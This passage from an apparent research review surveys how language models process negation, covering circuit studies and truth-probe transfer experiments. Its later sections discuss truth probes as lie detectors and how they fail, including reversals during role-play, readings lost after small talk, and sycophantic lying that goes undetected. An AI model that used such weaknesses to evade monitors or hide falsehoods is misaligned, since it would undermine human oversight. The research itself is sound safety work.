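Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this pattern varied. They also tended to favour one answer under negation, and repeated themselves more when that was the answer they should have avoided. Yoon and colleagues call this negation bias, and found it in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Part of the pattern may be circular, because the researchers identified each favoured answer from the model's answers to the negated questions. If those included repeats, an answer could count as favoured because the model often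 repeated it.

The questions are also strange. Hardly anyone asks "What is by no means the capital of India?", and a model could reasonably treat it as a mistake or a trick. The researchers filtered the questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately not for naturalness. The repetition rates therefore probably overstate how often these models would misread "not" in an ordinary sentence.

### Wrong answers despite an effect of "not"

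"Not" can affect a model's output even when the model answers wrongly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, separated accuracy from the effect of "not" using prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "dog" is right and "frog" is wrong. Each prompt had a positive version with "indeed" in place of "not". They wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, 648 prompts in total, and tested six models of around 7 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text.

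Negative accuracy is the share of "not" prompts on which the right word has a higher logit than the wrong one. Sensitivity only requires "not" to move the difference in the right direction:

[logit(dog) − logit(frog)] after "not" > [logit(dog) − logit(frog)] after "indeed"

If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 after "indeed" and by 1 after "not", the model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

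| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy after best ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

A model that ignored "not" would prefer "frog" almost every time and score around 5% on negative prompts. Negative accuracy near 50% therefore means that "not" reverses the preference in about half of the prompts, rather than that the model is guessing. The scores also depend on which two words the researchers compare. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and several wrong words for each prompt, negative accuracy rose greatly.

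The last column comes from an ablation called Attention Sink, which lets each token attend only to itself and to the first token, a start marker with no content. Attention heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. On these prompts, the final position already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to itself and the start marker, so the ablation should disturb a model less than deleting whole heads would. The researchers applied it from various starting layers through the last layer.

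Negative accuracy rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. The researchers infer that some late attention heads, which they call shortcut heads, favour words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", even when "amphibian" follows "not". In OLMo 2, negative accuracy fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, as if the model had learned these associations before it learned to override them.

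These heads explain only part of the poor accuracy that Zhou and colleagues attribute to them. About a third of the answers were still wrong even with the best starting layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts.

### From "not" to "not Y"

The same researchers considered two ways in which a model could process a prompt of the form "an X that is not Y". In *suppression*, it promotes everything that is an X and then pushes down whatever is Y. In *construction*, it builds a vector for "not Y" and promotes what fits. They traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found evidence of both, but more of construction:

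1. **Early attention copies "not" to the negated word.** The researchers took the activations at the end of Y ("amphibian"), reduced them to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier. By layer 4, it could tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not".
2. **Middle layers carry the result to the last position.** In Llama, ablating attention at the last position around layer 14 sharply lowered negative accuracy. Ablating it around layer 17, where there are shortcut heads, raised it.
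3. **The result resembles "not Y".** Applied to the output of these attention layers, the logit lens gave "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".
4. **Later MLPs promote specific answers.** For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one sparse autoencoder feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

To compare the two mechanisms, Zhou and colleagues had another language model check the ten words that attention promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18. In over 80% of prompts, the checking model found at least one word related to "not Y" in at least one layer. The same check on the most demoted words found a word related to Y in over 30% of prompts.

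The first figure comes from a lenient test, in which one related word out of 90 is enough. The checking model was even instructed to accept "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Stronger evidence is that such words were most common at layer 14, where the ablation did the most damage. The evidence for the last step is thin, because the researchers inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found only 13 interpretable ones, in 8 of the prompts.

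The first step still matters for the theory of negation because adding a fixed "not" vector to a claim can mark it for later layers to transform, even though it can't reverse the claim's truth. The activations of "amphibian" with and without "not" differed by a roughly constant direction. If the logit lens is accurate, attention and MLPs had turned the marked "gas" into something like "solid" by the middle of the model.

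### Weaker recall and a favourite substitute

Yoon and colleagues give a different account of how models answer questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B and studied cases where the model successfully changed its answer, for instance from "Madrid" to "Paris".

They first patched attention along one route at a time and measured how far this restored the model's original preference between the two answers. Patching the route from "not" to "the capital of" had its largest effect in layers 8 to 11, restoring 15% of the preference. Patching the route from there to the last position restored 22%, in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last position restored only 1.3%. Here too, information from "not" first moves to nearby words and influences the answer through them.

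Adding "not" changed the activation at the last position in much the same way whatever the question. For each question and its negated version, the researchers subtracted the original activation from the negated one, then averaged these differences across pairs. In layer 22, the differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean. Subtracting this mean from the negated question's activation restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. It contains little information about which city to name instead, so the model must determine that in later layers.

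The signal is less important in some other models. Removing it at one fixed layer per model raised the share of original answers from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5 9B, but the share stayed at 20% in Llama 3.1 8B. Those layers weren't the best choice for every model, and the removal had a larger effect at an earlier layer in Llama.

Three things then change in the later layers of Gemma 3 12B:

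- **Weaker recall of the original answer.** Some heads attend less to "Spain", the word from which the model recalls "Madrid". In one head in layer 31, attention to such words fell from 36% to 9%.
- **More information about the category.** Other heads attend more to "the capital of". On a question about colour, the logit lens translated one head's output as "color", "colour" and "pigment".
- **Promotion of a favourite.** Certain MLP neurons favour particular answers, and they tend to favour the same ones within a category even when the original answer differs.

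To test these components, the researchers reran the negated questions with some of the components set to their values from the original questions. Restoring five heads moved the preference 21% of the way back, restoring 256 neurons moved it 25%, and restoring both moved it 35%. Restoring random heads and neurons moved it by about 2% or less. The components contribute to the change in preference but don't explain most of it.

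The three roles also overlap. When the researchers removed one of the category heads, the original answer became more likely and the alternative less likely, so this head must also help to suppress the original. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons made both answers less likely, much more so for the original. Much of the apparent promotion of "Paris" may therefore be suppression of "Madrid".

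### What negation changes in the activation

To separate the kind of answer from the particular answer, Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method looks for a small subspace of the activations that controls some chosen aspect of the output. Let x be "What is the capital of Spain?" and x′ be "What is the capital of France?" The intervention is

h(new) = h(x) + UUᵀ(h(x′) − h(x))

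where U is a matrix with four columns at right angles to each other. Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace these columns span, so the swap leaves everything else in h(x) alone. Training adjusts U until the swap makes "Paris" as likely as possible as the answer about Spain. The result is a *candidate* subspace for cities. The researchers trained a *category* subspace in the same way, using pairs of questions that ask for different kinds of thing, such as a city and a sport.

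Unlike a linear probe, DAS selects directions for their effect on the model's answer. It searches for a swap that works, so its results need testing on new examples. On new pairs of questions, swapping the candidate subspaces in Gemma 3 12B moved the model's preference 32% to 38% of the way to the other answer, while swapping random subspaces hardly moved it. In Llama, swapping the candidate subspaces moved the preference only 9% to 14% of the way.

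With both subspaces fixed, the researchers found that "not" left the category part of an activation largely unchanged but moved the candidate part. Within each category, the candidate part moved in a similar direction whatever the original answer was, towards the answer the model most often gives under negation.

This is the best evidence for their account. A model that retrieved "Madrid" to rule it out should move away from Madrid on questions about Spain and away from Paris on questions about France. A shared direction suggests that the model instead defaults to a preferred answer, which works unless that answer is the one to avoid. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with people, who in several psychology experiments seem to recall the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude, though those experiments used different tasks.

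The same changes were present but weaker when Gemma repeated its answer. The layer-31 head's attention to words like "Spain" fell only to 17%. Doubling the neurons' response made the model abandon about 41% of its repeated answers. Yoon and colleagues conclude that suppression is too weak when the original answer has strong support. They have good evidence of weak suppression but less evidence of strong support, because the recall heads contributed no more to the original answer in failures than in successes in any of the four models.

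### Construction or substitution?

The two accounts share an outline but disagree about what the model promotes and why it fails.

| | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | Gemma 3 12B, tuned to follow instructions |
| "Not" first joins | "Amphibian" | "The capital of" |
| What the model promotes | Words that fit "not Y" | The category and a favourite answer |
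| What it suppresses | Words for Y, in some prompts | Recall of the original answer |
| Why it fails | Late heads favour words that go with Y | Suppression is too weak, or the favourite is wrong |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured suppression. Zhou and colleagues looked for words related to Y among the words that attention demotes most. A head that attends less to "Spain" no longer promotes "Madrid", but this doesn't put "Madrid" among the most demoted words. Their test could therefore miss the suppression that Yoon and colleagues found. The logit lens also can't easily distinguish a vector that means "not gas" from a general tendency to promote "solid" on questions about states of matter.

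The prompts probably explain more. "Gas", "in Asia" and "near the ocean" have familiar alternatives, which a model can represent when it reads a phrase like "not gas". "Not the capital of Spain" has no particular alternative, because it excludes only one city out of thousands. The question also doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to recall it before excluding it. If the model doesn't do so, a city it already favours is a sensible default. The contrast isn't perfect, since "not an amphibian" also rules out few animals, but that phrase names the class to avoid and has obvious alternatives such as mammals and birds.

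If the prompts are responsible, other studies of facts should also find weaker recall, and *How Language Models Compute Negation* does. It examined factual statements in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, and found that negation first merges with information about the relation and reaches the final position in the middle to late layers. The models then attend less to the subject of the statement. The paper concludes that negation doesn't flip a finished answer at the end, which fits both accounts.

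That study supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because it shares both a model family and a type of prompt with the study by Yoon and colleagues. The closest thing to a comparison within one model comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which one team studied untuned and the other tuned. Negation affected the last position at nearly the same depth in both versions, around layer 14 in one and layer 13 in the other. But the components that Yoon and colleagues identified had less effect in Llama than in Gemma. Restoring these components to their negated values after removing the negation signal cut the share of original answers from 57% to 17% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 21% to 14% in Llama. So the models seem to differ as well as the prompts, and running both sets of prompts through one model would show how much each contributes.

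Tariq, Cong and colleagues, in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, used made-up words so that the model had no facts to recall and no familiar opposites to draw on. In Gemma-2-27B, they found a small set of sparse autoencoder features in layer 10 that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusion. This suggests that some models have a general representation of negation that doesn't depend on the wording or the subject. It also means that a model can use negation without relying on answers it already favours, at least in simple logical tasks.

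Smaller models may have nothing like this. Tariq and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small was close to random on such tasks and relied on which words were present. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, are more positive about the same model. Using 12,000 pairs of sentences, they traced its handling of negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. They scored each pair by how likely a target word t was after each version of the sentence:

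score = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

They count a positive score as a failure. But if t is "France" and the sentence begins "Paris is (not) the capital of", a model that understands "not" should have a positive score. The 100% failure rate they report on capitals is therefore hard to interpret, and may even be a sign of success. Removing the heads raised the score on their own sentences but slightly lowered it on another dataset, from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads affect how the model responds to "not", but the experiment doesn't establish what they do.

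### Training a stronger correction

If negation fails because the correction is too weak, training could strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues propose a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which exaggerates the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits z:

z(β) = z(original) + β[z(negated) − z(original)]

With β = 1, this gives the model's ordinary logits on the negated question. The method raises β until some other answer beats the model's original answer by the same margin the original answer had on the original question. More confident answers therefore get a larger correction.

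For example, suppose Madrid has a logit of 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes these to 8 and 7. The model still answers "Madrid". Madrid originally led by 4, so Paris now has to lead by 4. Multiplying the changes by a β of about 2.7 achieves this, giving Madrid 4.7 and Paris 8.7. The model is then trained to match these exaggerated logits on the negated question, with a penalty for changing its responses to the original questions.

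They trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one of the factual benchmarks and compared the method with three standard ones. Unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on an answer borrowed from another question, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the borrowed answer to the original. The table gives results on the five benchmarks left out of training. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one in their group.

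| Training | Answer changed under negation | Changed answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Unlikelihood | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| DPO | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Only ALiT did well on all three measures, and it lowered the model's average score on general tests only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. With unlikelihood training and DPO, the model learned to avoid the original answer but often replaced it with something of the wrong kind. With supervised fine-tuning, it learned to give a few stock answers.

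ALiT amplifies a correction that already favours one answer, rather than teaching the model to work out what to exclude. When the favoured answer was the original one, training raised the rate of changed answers only from 34% to 40%. Prompting generally helps less. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana added warnings and personas to the prompt, which improved overall accuracy by at most 3.17%, although one type of negation question gained up to 25.14%.

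### Which claim does "not" apply to?

Each of these questions has only one claim to negate, so they don't test whether a model can apply "not" to one claim without applying it to another. A negation's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "The nurse did not leave, but the doctor stayed", the scope includes the nurse leaving but not the doctor staying.

Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether BERT and RoBERTa represent the scope of negation. They trained classifiers to tell from the activation at one word whether "not" appeared elsewhere in the sentence. If the models represent scope, the classifiers should be more accurate on words inside it. They were, but only by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points among words at the same distance from "not". Distance itself had a much larger effect on accuracy.

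They also used the fact that English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books". They hid words like "any" and "some", and trained classifiers to predict from another word's activation which type was hidden. When the hidden word was "any" or similar, accuracy was 1.4 to 8.7 points higher for words inside the scope of "not" than for words outside it, depending on the model.

As a control, Kletz and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the larger version of RoBERTa to detect "house", "often", "big" and "wrote", and found that each word was easier to detect from within its own clause than from outside it. The advantage was 1.1 to 5.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the scope of "not" in the same model. These models may therefore represent which words share a clause, and have no separate representation of the scope of negation.

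Clause boundaries are often enough to show what "not" applies to, as in the nurse and doctor example above. They aren't enough in "the doctor, not the porter, treated the nurse", where "not" applies only to the porter. The models tested were also small and old. Newer circuit studies found that "not" merges with nearby words, such as "amphibian" or "the capital of", but the closest phrase in their prompts was always the right one, so they don't show whether a model can pick the right phrase when another is closer.

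The box experiments described earlier come closer to testing scope in larger models, which often applied an object's removal from one box to other boxes as well. The negation signal could mislead a monitor in a similar way. The signal is nearly the same for every question, so finding it at the last position would show that the model is processing a negation, but not which claim it negates.

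## Probe transfer studies of truth and negation

Circuit studies of negation trace how "not" affects a model's computation, while truth probes are used to look for a representation of whether the whole statement is true. If a model has such a representation, a probe could read it without locating the negation or working out its scope. The probe should then score "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" as false, even though it contains the same names as the true statement "Berlin is the capital of Germany". Researchers have found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. They test whether a direction transfers by fitting it on one kind of statement and applying it to another.

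### Fitting a truth direction

The simplest method takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ₋:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

To score a new activation h, the probe subtracts the overall average from h and takes the dot product of the result with θ. A positive score counts as true. Logistic regression, a more common way to fit a linear probe, looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer the difference of means because logistic regression may tilt the boundary to reduce interference from another feature whose direction overlaps with truth. The probe's weights then no longer point along the truth direction.

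A probe can classify new statements accurately even if θ doesn't represent truth. "Berlin" occurs with "Germany" more often than with "Spain", so a probe that detects familiar pairings would correctly label "Berlin is the capital of Germany" true and "Berlin is the capital of Spain" false. It would probably also label most statements about inventors and chemical elements correctly, so testing it on new topics wouldn't reveal the problem. Testing it on negated statements would, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement but keeps the pairing.

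### Worse than chance on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether truth probes on LLaMA-30b transfer to negated statements. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, but not scientific facts. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. When "not" was added to the facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

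A score so far below chance is more informative than 50%. It means the probes detected something related to truth, but their predictions were reversed, as would happen if they were detecting familiar pairings.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned something other than truth. However, the negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training data, so a shortcut that failed on them would still have fitted nearly all of it.

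They also raise a conceptual objection that more training data can't remove. Even a probe that handles negation might track a property other than truth, such as whether most people believe the statement.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark studied the problem later that year in the LLaMA-2 models. They used short, unambiguous statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with their opposites. Patching experiments showed that whether the model treated a statement as true or false depended on activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, so they fitted their probes to those activations.

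True and false statements on one topic separated clearly, but the direction of separation could change. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in somewhat later layers and lined up in still later ones. True and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction to "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models, and perhaps later layers, represent more abstract properties. A less abstract property might be "close association", their term for a familiar pairing.

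If so, a probe should transfer better when its training data includes opposites, because close association then stops predicting truth. Adding negated statements about cities did improve transfer, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer, although few of the test statements resembled either. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on these number comparisons were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. It is hard to see how close association could explain that accuracy.

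Marks and Tegmark also ruled out the possibility that the probes only detect likely text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of statements about cities correlates with their probability at 0.85. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood did not match truth.

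They then tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked it to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added θ to its activations on false statements or subtracted θ from its activations on true ones. In the table, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Statements used to fit the direction, LLaMA-2-13B | Difference of means, false to true | Difference of means, true to false | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false |
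|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression, although both classified these statements about equally well. But the direction for likely text, in the last row, worked nearly as well as most of the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 for these statements. None of the statements in this test contained "not", so the test can't distinguish a truth direction from a direction for familiar pairings. Marks and Tegmark's evidence against the familiar-pairings explanation comes from the transfer experiments.

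### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negation by splitting the truth signal in two. A statement's activation is approximately

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which separates true from false one way round for affirmative statements and the other way round for negated ones. The product τ·p is positive whenever the claim without "not" is true. For "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", τ and p are both −1, so the product is +1, the same as for "Berlin is the capital of Germany". For simple facts like these, t_P therefore behaves just like a direction for familiar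 pairings.

Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe fitted on the two affirmative statements below has θ = (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). A probe fitted on all four statements has θ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score, affirmative-only probe | Score, probe fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
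| Berlin is the capital of Spain | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Spain | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe is wrong about both negated statements, while the other probe is right about all four because the polarity terms cancel out.

In general, a probe fitted on affirmative statements has θ = 2(t_G + t_P), and its score for a true negated statement is

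2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore inverts when t_P is longer than t_G, falls to chance when they are equally long, and works when t_G is longer. This also explains what Marks and Tegmark saw, since the directions for affirmative and negated statements would be opposed, at right angles or aligned in these three cases, respectively.

*Truth is Universal* reports this two-dimensional structure in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families. A classifier that estimates both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements. It was also about 95% accurate at detecting lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in role-played scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression, though there were only 52 scenarios.

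One reader asked Bürger whether the general direction, t_G, might itself be a mixture that includes, say, a feature that flips on French text. Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the input, but that the direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and the role-played lies.

### Models and layers

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute failures on negation to the model rather than the probe. They fitted four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

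| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the type of probe made almost no difference, even though one probe was the neural network that Levinstein and Herrmann had used. Bao and colleagues also fitted probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new affirmative statements, while probes on the trained model scored 1.0, so simple probes can't create a truth direction by themselves. But 0.5 is a very lenient threshold for success, and Bao and colleagues used only one layer per model.

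How well a truth probe transfers to negated statements depends heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. Probes in the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly.

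The lengths of t_G and t_P explain this well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction, t_G, for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the computation and not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

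This also weakens the case for attributing the failures to the model. Bao and colleagues took their activations from layers 12 and 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe fitted on affirmative statements should be close to the point where it stops inverting. The failures they found on two topics might disappear a few layers later. More capable models may still represent truth better, but they may also just form the general direction earlier relative to the layer the researchers chose.

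The timing fits the circuit studies, in which the effect of "not" reached the end of the prompt only around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe at layer 7 would read the claim before the model had finished applying "not" to it. The match is only suggestive, because the circuit studies used questions and unfinished sentences rather than complete statements.

### Harder statements and different prompts

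Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that the model can't evaluate by recall alone, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which requires counting. A probe fitted on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one fitted on two-city statements scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. Arithmetic showed a similar decline, with true and false statements clearly separated for one operation but very little for three. The researchers didn't check whether the model could classify these statements correctly when asked, so the signal may be weak because the model can't determine the answers rather than because the probe can't detect them.

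The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction at the last token was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. Leaving out "Answer:" brought it back close to the original, while changing the colon to a full stop made little difference. Different ways of asking about correctness produced very similar directions. One explanation is that the activation at "Answer:" encodes the reply the model is about to give, whereas the activation at the end of a bare statement encodes something about the statement.

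Asking the question also helped some probes generalize. A probe fitted on arithmetic with one operation scored 0.96 on simple facts without the question and 1.0 with it.

### When the lie comes early

Monitoring would require a truth direction that works in conversations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into short exchanges in which an assistant gives a true or false answer. They ran these exchanges through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. "Lie" here means a falsehood, since the researchers wrote the answers in advance.

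Probes fitted on single statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie, but very poorly to conversations where unrelated small talk followed the lie. Probes fitted on short conversations also transferred very poorly to these longer conversations. All of these probes read the last token, and after small talk, the truth of an earlier claim is of little use there. The model might still represent the claim as false at the words that state it, but this experiment didn't test those tokens.

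The researchers greatly improved transfer by ending every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contains a lie. A control phrase asking for a count of letters also helped, though less, so part of the gain came from making the endings alike. Adding the phrase about lying slightly reduced transfer between the short formats. The researchers also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before testing, which a monitor couldn't do for a single conversation whose format and topic are unknown.

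### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A small shift in the probe's threshold would be easy to correct. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found complete reversals. They fitted a factuality direction on Gemma 3 27B with yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". For each set of questions they calculated a margin, where φ is the probe's score, q a question, and a⁺ and a⁻ its right and wrong answers:

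margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A negative margin means that the wrong answers score as more factual than the right ones.

In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the assistant gave two reversed answers. The direction's margin between factual and non-factual answers to unrelated science questions then became negative. The direction may have tracked which reply was appropriate, which is normally the factual one. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training data, so that it had to separate facts from non-facts whichever reply was appropriate.

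The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant gradually claims to be conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Margins for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way.

| Questions | Correct answers, no conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
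|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on treating "no" as the factual answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, and that answer is disputable. The chakras conversation has less of this problem.

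The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts that Gemma hadn't produced. A conversation about consciousness that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the representation switched back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one in which a model with Gemma's name becomes conscious. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4B version.

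Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change with the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The switching between speakers supports this, since a lasting change of belief shouldn't reverse with every turn. But they tested only a few conversations, and they read activations after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't verify that these representations cause the model's answers.

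### Truth, belief or the context

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that, in Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others. A probe fitted on facts about the world could therefore classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo never existed. A direction that tracked truth itself shouldn't work for fiction or reverse during a conversation about chakras.

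They also had the model process true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because those went against the user's instruction. A probe that tracked only the facts should score near 0, and one that tracked only what the user expected should score near 1. Probes from the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither the facts alone nor the user's expectations alone.

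The same probes also scored close to chance when the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. The model may sometimes have taken the user's opinion as evidence, in which case it wasn't lying and the probes had nothing to detect. A probe fitted on all the datasets did well on each one, which shows that a more general direction exists. But steering along the most general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. A probe's success across datasets therefore isn't evidence that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

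Another possibility is that the direction tracks the model's own belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water", labelled as correct or incorrect, followed by a hypothesis such as "The children are wet". Probe scores for the hypothesis generally changed with the premise, as a belief should. Moving the premise's activation along the truth direction also changed the hypothesis's score, which suggests that the models use this direction to draw inferences. But the score often changed with unrelated premises and even strings of random characters, which shouldn't affect a belief about whether the children are wet.

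A truth direction may depend on context because of how models learn it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that develops a truth direction when true statements in its training text tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helps the network predict what comes next. If large models learn the direction for a similar reason, it should reflect the kind of text they are reading as well as the facts.

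The direction is best described as tracking what the model treats as true in its current context, including the role it is playing. For a plain factual statement with nothing before it, this usually matches both the truth and whatever the model could be said to believe. In a conversation, the three can differ. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and kept it fixed while the user replied, and the probe's readings followed the answer that the model kept. A monitor that compares a model's statements with such a probe could miss a falsehood that the model has come to treat as true during a conversation, because the probe's reading would have changed along with the answer.

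## Probing and intervention studies of stance

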